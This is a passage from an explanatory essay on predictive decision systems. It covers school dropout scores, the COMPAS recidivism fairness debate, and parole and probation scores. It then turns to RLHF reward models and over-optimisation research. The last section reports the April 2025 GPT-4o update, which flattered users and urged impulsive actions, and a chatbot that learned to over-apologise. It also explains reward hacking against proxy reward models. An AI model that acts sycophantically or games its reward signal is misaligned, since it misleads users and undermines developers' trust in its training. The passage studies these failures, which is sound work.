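That is too high for this case. The informal formula drops constants and leaves out b, the share of people who would benefit from help. The full theorem requires b to be below 10%, α and the improvement in prediction to be smaller than an unspecified threshold, and the increase in places to be no larger than α. Perdomo's bounds also assume that α is smaller than b, so they don't cover a capacity of 10%. Even where the theorem applies, its upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of more than ten. The theorem is more useful for estimating how fast the ratio grows as places become scarcer than for estimating the ratio itself.

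For a capacity of 10%, one can calculate the ratio directly from Perdomo's expression for V:

V(α, γ) = ∫ Φ((γz + Φ⁻¹(b)) / √(1 − γ²)) φ(z) dz, for z from Φ⁻¹(1 − α) to infinity.

Here φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. The integral adds up the chances of benefiting for everyone who gets a place. The table applies it to a population of 10,000 and compares adding 100 places with raising γ by 0.01, which increases the explained variance from 20% to about 20.9%.

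| Share who would benefit (b) | Extra beneficiaries from 100 more places | Extra beneficiaries from better prediction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| 20% | 38 | 7.5 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 74 | 6.4 | 11.6 |

Extra places do more good than improving the predictor in every row, but improving the predictor can still be the better purchase if it costs much less. Suppose 20% of people would benefit and each place costs $2,000. The 100 places would cost $200,000, or about $5,200 for each extra person who benefits. A survey that improved the predictor by the same step for $20,000 would cost about $2,700 per extra beneficiary. The survey would remain the better purchase until its price reached about $39,000.

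When gains vary continuously, as with added years of life, Perdomo uses a linear model with a simpler formula. If gains are normally distributed with positive mean μ and standard deviation σ, and α is below one half, then V = αμ + γσφ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α)). A lottery for the places would achieve αμ, and prediction adds the second term. If everyone would gain about the same amount, σ is small and a lottery does nearly as well as the best predictor.

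### Finding the people worst off

Many agencies care less about the average gain than about reaching the people in most need. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025) adopt this second goal in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*. An agency can screen a share α of the population and wants to find everyone in the worst-off share β. V becomes the proportion of the worst-off whom the agency screens, and there is no penalty for screening anyone else.

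With normally distributed outcomes and errors, a small increase in capacity does at least as much good as an equal increase in R², the share of variance explained, under fairly ordinary conditions. It is enough, for example, that R² is between 0.15 and 0.85, β is between 3% and 50%, and α is no larger than β. Better prediction helps most when R² is close to zero or one. Near zero, the agency is choosing almost at random, so even a crude predictor helps a lot. Near one, if the agency has exactly enough places for everyone in need, a little more accuracy removes the last mistakes.

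Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues tested this on administrative records of 274,515 German jobseekers. They trained a model on unemployment spells that began in 2010 and 2011, and used it to predict the length of spells that began in 2015. The model had an R² of 0.15, which is typical for predictions of this kind. About 15% of spells lasted more than a year, the legal definition of long-term unemployment in Germany. Screening the 10% of jobseekers with the longest predicted spells found 28% of these cases, and screening 25% found 56%. To find three-quarters of them, an employment office would need to screen about 40% of jobseekers, 25 percentage points more than the share who were long-term unemployed.

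The researchers then simulated larger changes. When they started from the trained model, adding ten points of screening capacity generally helped find more of the long-term unemployed than adding ten points of R². When they started from random selection, improving prediction helped more once the office could screen at least 10% of jobseekers. They also tried a simpler model, a decision tree small enough to print on one sheet of paper. Using it reduced the share of high-risk jobseekers found by only 1 to 8%, and an office could make up the difference by screening more people. Whether that is cheaper than running the complex model depends on local salaries and computing costs.

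### What the ratio takes as given

The two versions of V differ on whose welfare counts. One adds up gains across the whole population, while the other gives credit only for reaching the worst-off. Also, the people at greatest risk are not necessarily those whom a programme helps most. Rambjer (2025), who studied the assignment of jobseekers to training and other programmes, notes that for this reason even a perfect forecast of unemployment may fail to maximise welfare.

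Someone must also decide what each benefit is worth. The probit model counts every success as one, and the German study uses a twelve-month cutoff because German law does. Perdomo limits his results to help that benefits people, but a risk label can itself do harm. The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) quotes Kennise Perry, who attended Milwaukee's public schools and objected to listing children as high risk: "you're not even giving them a chance, you're already labeling them". If labels discourage students, V should include that loss, but no formula for the ratio gives its size.

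Costs come from outside as well. An agency probably knows what another caseworker earns, but it is less likely to have a price for lost privacy, which Perdomo counts as a cost of collecting more data about people to improve predictions.

The ratio compares only the options someone has put into it. An agency could instead improve the help itself, for instance with better tutoring. In Perdomo's linear model, each unit of improvement in the average gain adds α to V. The agency could also spend the money on something else. A high ratio shows that an existing programme should add places before it pays for more accuracy, but the programme might still be a poor use of its budget. To find out, Wisconsin would need to estimate what the same money could do elsewhere, for example in its five worst-performing high schools, and value both results on a common scale. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in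 *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, recommend weighing the total cost of owning a prediction system, including its upkeep, against the other changes an organisation could make.

### The case against predictive optimisation

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object to the whole practice of making decisions about individuals by using machine learning to predict their futures. They argue that these systems fail to deliver the accuracy, fairness and efficiency that developers promise, and that the public should presume each one illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise.

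The central objection is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. A student may be very likely to leave school because the family is moving to another city, in which case counselling will achieve little. Predictions can also reflect the effects of help that people already receive. One hospital model predicted a low risk of readmission for patients with asthma, because hospitals tended to put them in intensive care, where they got better treatment. Using the score to withhold that treatment would have made the prediction false.

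Kleinberg and co-authors argued earlier that a forecast is enough for many decisions. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella only needs to know whether it will rain, since the umbrella has no effect on the weather. Wang and colleagues reply that they have found no policy problem where one could choose the best action without estimating its effects.

They add six further objections. The target may be a poor proxy, as health-care costs were, and the training data may come from a different population. Social outcomes are hard to predict, and errors can fall unequally on different groups. People need a way to contest decisions, but explanations and appeals take up the staff time that automation was meant to save. People also adapt to the rules. One proposal would have allocated donor kidneys by the years of life a transplant was likely to add. It failed partly because patients whose kidneys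 stopped working at a younger age would have had a better chance of getting one.

To test how widely the objections apply, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 documents, found 47 possible examples and chose eight consequential ones. They report evidence for every objection in every case. More than half of these 56 findings rest on partial or circumstantial evidence. The researchers attribute this to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. Because they chose cases that were important and had available documentation, the findings don't show how often such systems fail in general.

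Their central objection applies well to DEWS, but their objection about unpredictable outcomes applies less well because DEWS ranked students by risk with reasonable success. The school-only alternative falls outside their definition because its decisions are about schools instead of individuals, but a school-level model can still have a poor target or outdated data.

### The alternatives agencies actually use

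An agency with too few places has to choose who gets one. Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual*, argue that critics should compare an algorithm with the method it would replace. In American social policy, officials usually pick a few attributes that seem relevant, set thresholds by hand and combine them into a rule that sorts people into categories. Such rules are often crude, officials seldom test whether they achieve their purpose, and organised groups can lobby for a category of their own. An agency may still reach more people in need by using flawed predictions than by using such a rule.

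Wang and colleagues accept part of this reply. They agree that a predictive system may be legitimate if every available alternative, including shutting it down, either leaves its faults in place or causes other serious harm. But they think the alternatives are better than developers suggest. Simple formulas that people can work out by hand are often as accurate as machine learning, and institutions that hold a lottery among people who meet a minimum standard at least admit how little anyone can predict.

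There is some evidence that data-driven targeting can help. Liu and colleagues, who include Perdomo and the four critics of predictive optimisation, report that an advising programme using student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points in a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University. The trial tested the whole programme, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from prediction and how much came from the advice.

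Wisconsin DPI withdrew DEWS on 12 October 2023, saying that it wanted to explore tools that meet the current needs of schools and students. In the meantime, its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* page advises districts to keep using local data to guide dropout prevention. Anyone proposing a new score would now have to test it against those local methods.

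## Recidivism scores: fairness criteria that cannot all be met

In Wisconsin, White and non-White students with the same chance of graduating could have very different dropout scores. COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict which defendants will reoffend, largely avoids this fault with respect to race. It still became one of the best-known examples of a biased algorithm, because its mistakes fell more heavily on Black defendants. Researchers have since proved that when two groups reoffend at different rates, no imperfect score can both avoid the fault found in Wisconsin and distribute its mistakes equally between the groups.

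### The dispute over COMPAS

The company Northpointe developed COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Broward County, Florida, used it mainly to decide whom to release before trial. Defendants filled in a questionnaire when they arrived at the jail, and the software turned their answers into scores from 1 to 10 without using race as an input. Northpointe classed scores of 1 to 4 as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

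ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, obtained the scores of everyone the county assessed in 2013 and 2014 and searched public records for later arrests. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) combines the medium and high scores into one "higher risk" label and counts a new arrest within two years as reoffending.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
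| Rearrested within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom the score labels higher risk. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom it labels low risk. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people labelled higher risk who go on to reoffend.

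ProPublica stressed the error rates. Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as White ones to have been labelled higher risk, and White defendants who did reoffend were much more likely than Black ones to have been labelled low risk. Counting only scores of 8 to 10 as higher risk lowered the false positive rates to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for White defendants, but left Black defendants three times as likely to be wrongly labelled higher risk.

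Northpointe replied that a higher-risk label meant much the same for both groups, since about six in ten people given the label in each group were rearrested. Equal PPV across groups is called predictive parity. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, defended COMPAS on the closely related ground of calibration, meaning that each score corresponded to much the same risk in both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalysed the data and found that COMPAS came close to meeting both criteria. The remaining differences did not disadvantage Black defendants. Among defendants with low scores, 35% of Black defendants and 29% of White defendants were rearrested, so the low label slightly understated the risk for Black defendants.

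ProPublica overstated the overall rearrest rate because it dropped people it could not follow for two years but kept those who had already been rearrested. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) puts the correct rate at 36.2% instead of 45.1%. The correction changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity ProPublica reported in those rates remains.

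### Why the criteria conflict

Take a group of N people, of whom a share p reoffend. This share is the group's base rate. The score correctly flags pN(1 − FNR) of the reoffenders. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who do not reoffend gives Chouldechova's identity:

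FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and the same false negative rate (FNR) but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless every flag is correct. Suppose the PPV is 0.6 and the FNR is 0.4 in both groups, but 50% of one group reoffends and 30% of the other. The false positive rate is then 0.4 in the first group and about 0.17 in the second.

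| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Other people wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 120/700 = 17% |

Both groups are treated the same way. In each, the score flags 60% of reoffenders, and 60% of the people it flags reoffend. But the group with the higher base rate has more people wrongly flagged and fewer people who don't reoffend, so a larger share of its non-reoffenders are wrongly flagged.

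*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related theorem about three conditions for scores that are probabilities, with no cutoff. The scores must be calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend. The average score of reoffenders must be the same in both groups, and so must the average score of people who do not reoffend.

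To prove this, let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its reoffenders and y the average score of everyone else in it. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to its base rate, so px + (1 − p)y = p. Rearranging gives p/(1 − p) = y/(1 − x). Since x and y are the same for both groups, the base rates must be the same too. The only exception is perfect prediction, where x = 1 and y = 0, so dividing by 1 − x is impossible.

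The three conditions are therefore compatible only when the base rates are equal or prediction is perfect. Coming close to all three requires coming close to one of these exceptions, and COMPAS is far from perfect prediction. It ranked the risks of a random pair of defendants correctly about 64% of the time. Even with equal base rates, meeting all three conditions would not make the scores informative, because a court could meet them by giving every defendant the same score. The theorem also applies to a judge who estimates risks without a computer.

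These results prove that the criteria conflict, but not which one should give way, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly decline to recommend one. Nor do the results prove that the gap in error rates in Broward County had to be as wide as it was. If both groups had had the error rates of the whole sample, an FPR of 32% and an FNR of 37%, the PPV would have been 67% for Black defendants and 56% for White defendants. A court might or might not accept that difference in PPV in exchange for equal error rates.

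### The case for each criterion

If a score of 7 meant a 60% risk of reoffending for one group and 45% for another, a judge at a bail hearing who knew this would have a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to race. Kleinberg and colleagues give this as the reason for wanting calibration. Equal error rates can't help the judge in the same way, because they are calculated separately for people who reoffend and people who don't, and nobody knows at the hearing which defendants will reoffend.

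The people who bear the mistakes have a different complaint. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble has done nothing to deserve a greater chance of detention than a similar person from another group. Chouldechova expresses the harm as a formula for a simple sentencing rule, which gives the longest permitted sentence to anyone above the cutoff and the shortest to everyone else. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference between the groups' sentences is

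(longest sentence − shortest sentence) × (difference in false positive rates).

If defendants labelled higher-risk get sentences a year longer than those labelled lower-risk, the Broward false positive rates imply that Black defendants who would not have reoffended get sentences about 2.6 months longer, on average, than White defendants who would not have reoffended. Longer criminal records explain only part of this gap. Among people who were not rearrested, the odds of a higher-risk label were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for White ones, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge.

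Chouldechova calculates that equalising the false positive rates while keeping PPV equal would mean missing about 70% of Black reoffenders, up from 28%. She thinks it may be better, at least in some cases, to let PPV differ. Courts could do this by setting a separate cutoff for each race, but American law makes that difficult. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2025) explain in *How May U.S. Courts Scrutinize Their Recidivism Risk Assessment Tools?* that any government rule that classifies people by race has to be the least restrictive way of serving a compelling interest.

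Statistical parity, another common criterion, requires the same share of each group to be labelled higher risk. Chouldechova finds it useful in hiring or admissions but hard to justify for predicting reoffending. Individual fairness requires similar people to receive similar scores, so someone must first define what makes two defendants similar. Nguyen and colleagues describe an experiment that asked members of the public about this similarity. The researchers concluded that a measure of it should take account of age and sex but ignore race, although most participants also wanted all three left out of the model's inputs.

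### Arrest is not the same as reoffending

ProPublica and its critics both tested COMPAS against arrests, but courts care about new crimes, most of which police never solve. Chouldechova cites FBI figures for 2015, when American police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. Some of the Broward County defendants counted as false positives may have reoffended without getting caught.

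Using rearrest as a proxy for reoffending distorts comparisons between groups most when the police catch reoffenders in one group more often than in another. Suppose 40% of each of two groups reoffend, and the police catch three-quarters of the reoffenders in one group but only half in the other. The rearrest rates are then 30% and 20%. A score that is perfectly calibrated to rearrest will rate the first group as riskier, although its members reoffend no more often. Health-care costs misrepresented medical need in much the same way. In the policing example, both groups reoffend at the same rate, so the impossibility theorem would not apply to actual reoffending, but a court with only arrest records could not tell that the rates were equal.

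It is unknown how much of the 12-point gap in Broward County's rearrest rates this explains. The distortion is probably large for drug offences. Megan Stevenson, an economist and law professor, told ProPublica that Black and White Americans use illegal drugs at roughly the same rate, but that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods leads to more arrests. That pattern may not hold for robbery or murder.

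### The cutoff and the cost of a mistake

A court could not decide whom to detain from a risk score alone, even if the score were perfectly calibrated for actual reoffending. Suppose the court considers a missed reoffence four times as bad as detaining someone who would not have reoffended, and assigns no loss to correct decisions. For a defendant whose risk of reoffending is r, the expected loss is 4r for release and 1 − r for detention. Detention has the lower expected loss when 1 − r < 4r, which means r is above 0.2.

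More generally, if a missed reoffence is k times as bad as a wrongful detention, the threshold that minimises expected harm is 1/(1 + k). Chouldechova cites estimates of k from 2.6 to more than 15, which give thresholds from 28% down to about 6%. Someone who thinks a wrongful detention is ten times as bad as a missed reoffence would not detain anyone whose risk was below 91%. People could disagree this much about the threshold while agreeing about every defendant's risk.

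A threshold of 20% would be severe. Even among people with low scores, 31% were rearrested within two years in ProPublica's data, or about 24% using Barenstein's lower overall rate. A court that applied the four-to-one ratio to any rearrest would therefore detain many people whom COMPAS labelled low risk. This is a good reason to doubt that one ratio can cover every offence. ProPublica's count included minor offences such as driving with an expired licence, and few people would detain four harmless defendants to prevent one of those. The ratio is easier to defend for violent crime, but only 20% of the people whom COMPAS flagged as a risk for violence were rearrested for it, so the average flagged person was right at the threshold.

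The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general argument in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), long before courts had such software. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be, he argued, depends on how serious a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. He concluded that scientists make value judgements as scientists, not just as citizens, because accepting and rejecting hypotheses is part of their job.

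Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that a scientist's proper job is to assign probabilities to hypotheses and leave others to act on them. How serious a mistake is depends on the action taken, and the same hypothesis can bear on many actions. A given level of confidence that a vaccine contains no live polio virus might justify injecting it into pet monkeys but not into children. Rudner had anticipated part of this reply, writing that anyone who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p.

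Jeffrey's division of labour suits some court tools. Chohlas-Wood's *Understanding risk assessment instruments in criminal justice* describes the Public Safety Assessment, which estimates a defendant's risks of a new conviction, a new violent conviction and a missed court date. A separate framework translates the results into recommended conditions of release, and a judge can overrule it. Officials can change the framework without changing the predictions. If a tool reports only "low", "medium" or "high", however, its designers have already chosen some of the thresholds. Rudner and Jeffrey disagreed about the scientist's role, but a court has to decide whether to release the defendant, and on either philosopher's account that decision depends on how bad the possible mistakes would be.

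### Changing what a high score leads to

Chouldechova's sentencing formula also shows how to reduce the harm without changing the score. If the longest and shortest sentences are six months apart instead of a year, the gap between the groups falls from 2.6 months to 1.3. If a high score leads to help instead of punishment, a false positive may even benefit the person. The federal courts use Post Conviction Risk Assessment scores in this way, to guide efforts to reduce reoffending. Error rates still differ between groups when base rates do. The difference matters less, though it still matters because people with false negatives miss out on help, which hurts more when places are scarce.

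Louisiana's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University used a federal grant to build a score called TIGER, which was meant to identify the prisoners who most needed counselling, addiction treatment and job training. A 2024 law made a low-risk score a condition of parole for people already in prison. ProPublica and Verite News reported in 2025 that about 13,000 people, nearly half the state's prisoners, had moderate or high scores, although not all of them were otherwise eligible for parole. One was Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind man of 70 who uses a wheelchair. The prison had cancelled his parole hearing because his score was moderate. Most of the score comes from facts such as age at first arrest, and nothing a prisoner does in prison can lower it.

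Seven criminal justice experts told the reporters that no other state uses scores to exclude prisoners from parole automatically. In the governor's first two years the board paroled 185 people, down from 858 in the previous two, according to a later count by ProPublica. The score is only one cause of the drop. The same reforms required unanimous votes and three years of good behaviour, and the board's director points out that an earlier law had already released many of the easier cases. Still, a moderate score, which once helped a prisoner get into a class, now keeps him from a hearing.

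Scores can also reduce the number of people confined. Chohlas-Wood describes a simulation of pretrial decisions using a two-item checklist, the defendant's age and number of missed court dates. Following it would have cut detentions by 30% with no corresponding rise in misconduct. *Algorithms in Judges’ Hands* compares more than 10,000 Broward County court records from before and after COMPAS. People with low scores were much less likely to be confined than comparable people had been before COMPAS, and people with high scores were much more likely to be. Overall confinement fell for both Black and White defendants, though a racial bias remained. Looking only at the gap between groups would miss that fall, but a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes of it.

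### What courts and rule-makers have chosen

American law has not settled on one of the competing criteria. Nguyen and colleagues searched constitutional cases, statutes and regulations for anything resembling the researchers' definitions of fairness. They found rules about which inputs a tool may use and about outcomes for groups, but no statute or regulation requiring similar individuals to receive similar scores. The Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a law's unequal effect on racial groups is relevant but does not by itself make the law unconstitutional. California's statute on pretrial tools requires reports of data including risk levels and accuracy by race and gender, but it does not specify which measure should be used to judge a gap between groups or how large a gap is too large.

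Rule-makers agree that race should be left out of the inputs, but they disagree about sex. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court approved of COMPAS's use of gender because it made the score more accurate. New Jersey forbids pretrial recommendations that discriminate by gender, which Nguyen and colleagues read as a stance against using gender. Pennsylvania's regulations include sex and age as risk factors, while Oregon's include neither.

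Among high-scoring defendants in the Broward data, 61% of men were rearrested within two years, but only 48% of women. The county did not use the separate version of COMPAS that Northpointe offers for women, so the same score overstated a woman's risk. A ban on considering sex would protect women from different treatment but leave them with that error. One could even argue that New Jersey's wording requires a tool to take account of sex, since ignoring it puts women at a disadvantage.

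The European Union's AI Act prohibits basing a prediction of whether someone will offend solely on profiling or personality traits. Nguyen and colleagues think this probably rules out demographic inputs altogether, but the word "solely" allows a narrower reading. Dutch probation officers were still using a score that included age and gender when the country's justice inspectorate reported on it in February 2026.

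That score, OxRec, informs advice to prosecutors and judges about 44,000 times a year. The inspectorate said in a statement on Privacy-Web that someone had swapped two formulas in the software, and that the risk estimate was wrong in about a quarter of the recommendations as a result. The estimate was often too low for drug users and people with serious mental illness. OxRec's original developers told NL Times that the fault lay in the local software, not in their model. The probation service paused OxRec, according to a government note in the official Dutch gazette, Officiële Bekendmakingen.

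Swapped formulas are clearly an error, and a programmer can correct them. The inspectorate also objected that some of OxRec's variables could lead to discrimination, and the remedy for that is less obvious. Members of parliament asked the minister whether it was justifiable to drop proven risk factors for fear of discrimination, and how dropping them would affect accuracy. In answers published by Officiële Bekendmakingen, the minister confirmed that neighbourhood, income and education correlate with reoffending, and said that the probation service was investigating possible discriminatory elements. The correlation is a reason to expect less accurate predictions without those variables, but it does not settle whether a defendant should get a worse report for living in a poor neighbourhood.

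## Chatbots trained on predicted human approval

Hospitals and courts scored people who were already patients or defendants, whereas training a chatbot involves searching for a version whose answers score well. The score is often a prediction of what people will approve of. A computer repeatedly adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher, which also makes any type of answer that scores well for a bad reason more common. In April 2025, this kind of training contributed to a version of ChatGPT so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

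### From comparisons to a trained chatbot

Developers start with a language model that can already produce reasonable answers. They show people a question with two answers and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a reward model, a model that predicts which outputs people prefer. It is usually a language model altered to produce a single number, r, for each answer. The standard formula for turning two scores into a prediction is the Bradley–Terry model:

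P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises an answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score would leave these probabilities unchanged. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

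The chatbot then writes answers to a batch of questions, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This loop repeats many times. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give its usual objective:

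maximise (average reward) − β × (KL divergence from the original chatbot)

The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the chatbot's answer probabilities from their original values. It is the average, over the trained chatbot's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. If the original chatbot gave a certain answer once in a hundred times and the trained one always gives it, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6. The number β sets the size of the penalty for diverging. Developers include this penalty because the reward model was trained only on certain kinds of answers, and its scores for very different ones may be worthless.

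A reward model's scores can also be wrong for ordinary answers. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The chatbot trained on its scores apologised more and more, until the training collapsed.

### The GPT-4o update

By April 2025, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT, and GPT-4o was one of the models behind it. OpenAI trained GPT-4o with a combination of reward signals, including whether answers were correct, helpful and safe, and whether users liked them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of earlier conversations.

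The update generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, though several were more concerned about tone and style than flattery. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, but the company did not test for it before release. OpenAI weighed the testers' unease against the favourable results and decided to release the update.

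OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and called the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

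The second account is more specific. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user describes a reckless plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 on the user-approval signal, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.8. Training maximises a weighted average of the two signals.

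| Weight on user approval | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.545 |
| 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.635 |

If three changes each add 0.15 to the weight on approval, the candid answer still scores higher after any one or two of them. After all three, the flattering answer scores higher by only 0.015, but an optimiser that searches hard enough will still favour it.

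OpenAI called this an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change. Still, the explanation also helps to account for the favourable user test, which measured, among other things, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback that the update had been trained to improve. A good result was therefore weak evidence that the answers were better. The testers' impressions were vaguer but more independent of the new signal.

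Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky. OpenAI says this feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. Both could be right, because a thumbs-down can help identify faults even if training a model to earn thumbs-ups is risky. OpenAI has promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over behaviour problems even when user tests look good.

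### Measuring over-optimisation

The April update showed that training on approval can go wrong, but it did not measure how far optimisation can safely go. To measure that, researchers need to track the goal itself as the proxy score rises, and collecting enough human judgements to do so is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model in place of people, with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used most of these judgements to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised chatbots against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

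One of their methods, best-of-n sampling, needs no further training. The chatbot writes n answers, and the method keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As n grows, selection favours high proxy scores more strongly, and the chosen answers move further from the chatbot's typical ones. If no two answers tie, the KL divergence between the distribution of chosen answers and the chatbot's original distribution is log n − (n − 1)/n. This is because an answer that beats a share u of the chatbot's answers becomes nu^(n−1) times as likely as before, and averaging the logarithm of that factor over the chosen answers gives the formula.

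Gao and colleagues found that the gold score followed a simple curve in d, the square root of the KL divergence:

gold score = d(a − bd)

Here a reflects how much early optimisation helps, and b how quickly the gains shrink. The curve peaks at d = a/(2b). With illustrative values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, that is d = 2, which takes about 150 answers. The proxy score keeps rising, and for simplicity the table assumes it equals d. The gold score is measured in standard deviations, with zero set at the original chatbot's average answer.

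| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance d, and proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 4.00 | 0 |

A developer who saw only the proxy score would think that 60,000 answers gave a much better result than 150. The decline in the gold score is also easy to miss in a small experiment, because the score barely moves between 150 and 1,000 answers.

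Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results at n = 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a curve of a slightly different form, d(α − β log d), where β is a fitted constant, not the penalty coefficient in the training objective. It also needed far more KL divergence for the same improvement. Larger reward models and more comparisons generally gave better gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Penalising KL divergence worked much like stopping the training early, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

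Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in the gold score mainly to answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for instance, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Random noise in the proxy can't explain the fall if the noise is normally distributed and independent of quality. Such noise would make the proxy overstate the quality of the chosen answers, but choosing answers with higher proxy scores would still raise the gold score.

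Later work has kept the basic finding but changed some details. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 8,192 answers per question, to study how the safe amount of optimisation depends on the amount of preference data. In their theory, the best achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed, so K should grow with log M. Their experiments fitted this well, but the returns diminish steeply: going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, the range they tested, raises √log M by only 40%. They have not yet tested the law with human preferences. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which studies reward models that write out their verdicts, also found that larger reward models led to better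 results, even when the reward models were already bigger than the chatbot they were training.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists three patterns from earlier research besides the rise and fall: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a model trained for legal reasoning, seems to show an early decline. Between the 15th and 45th training steps, accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33% as the proxy reward rose. The KL divergence was still below 0.01, compared with 4 at the peak in the example above. Gao and colleagues had warned against comparing KL figures between training methods, and a distance that is safe with one method may not be safe with another.

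In all the gold-model experiments, the goal is itself a reward model. The experiments measure how badly a small model imitates a large one, but not any gap between the large model and what people want. Raters can prefer an answer that only looks right, and people disagree about what a good answer is, which leaves open whose preferences to combine. The true peak could come earlier or later than the peak in the gold score.

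### Why the largest errors matter most

The experiments show that over-optimisation happens, but they don't say which proxies will suffer from it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, approach this question with the equation

M = G + ξ

where M is the proxy score, G is the goal and ξ is the error. Optimising harder means keeping a smaller share of the candidates, those with the highest M. If the error is independent of the goal, the outcome depends on the tails of the two distributions, that is, on how quickly extreme values become rare.

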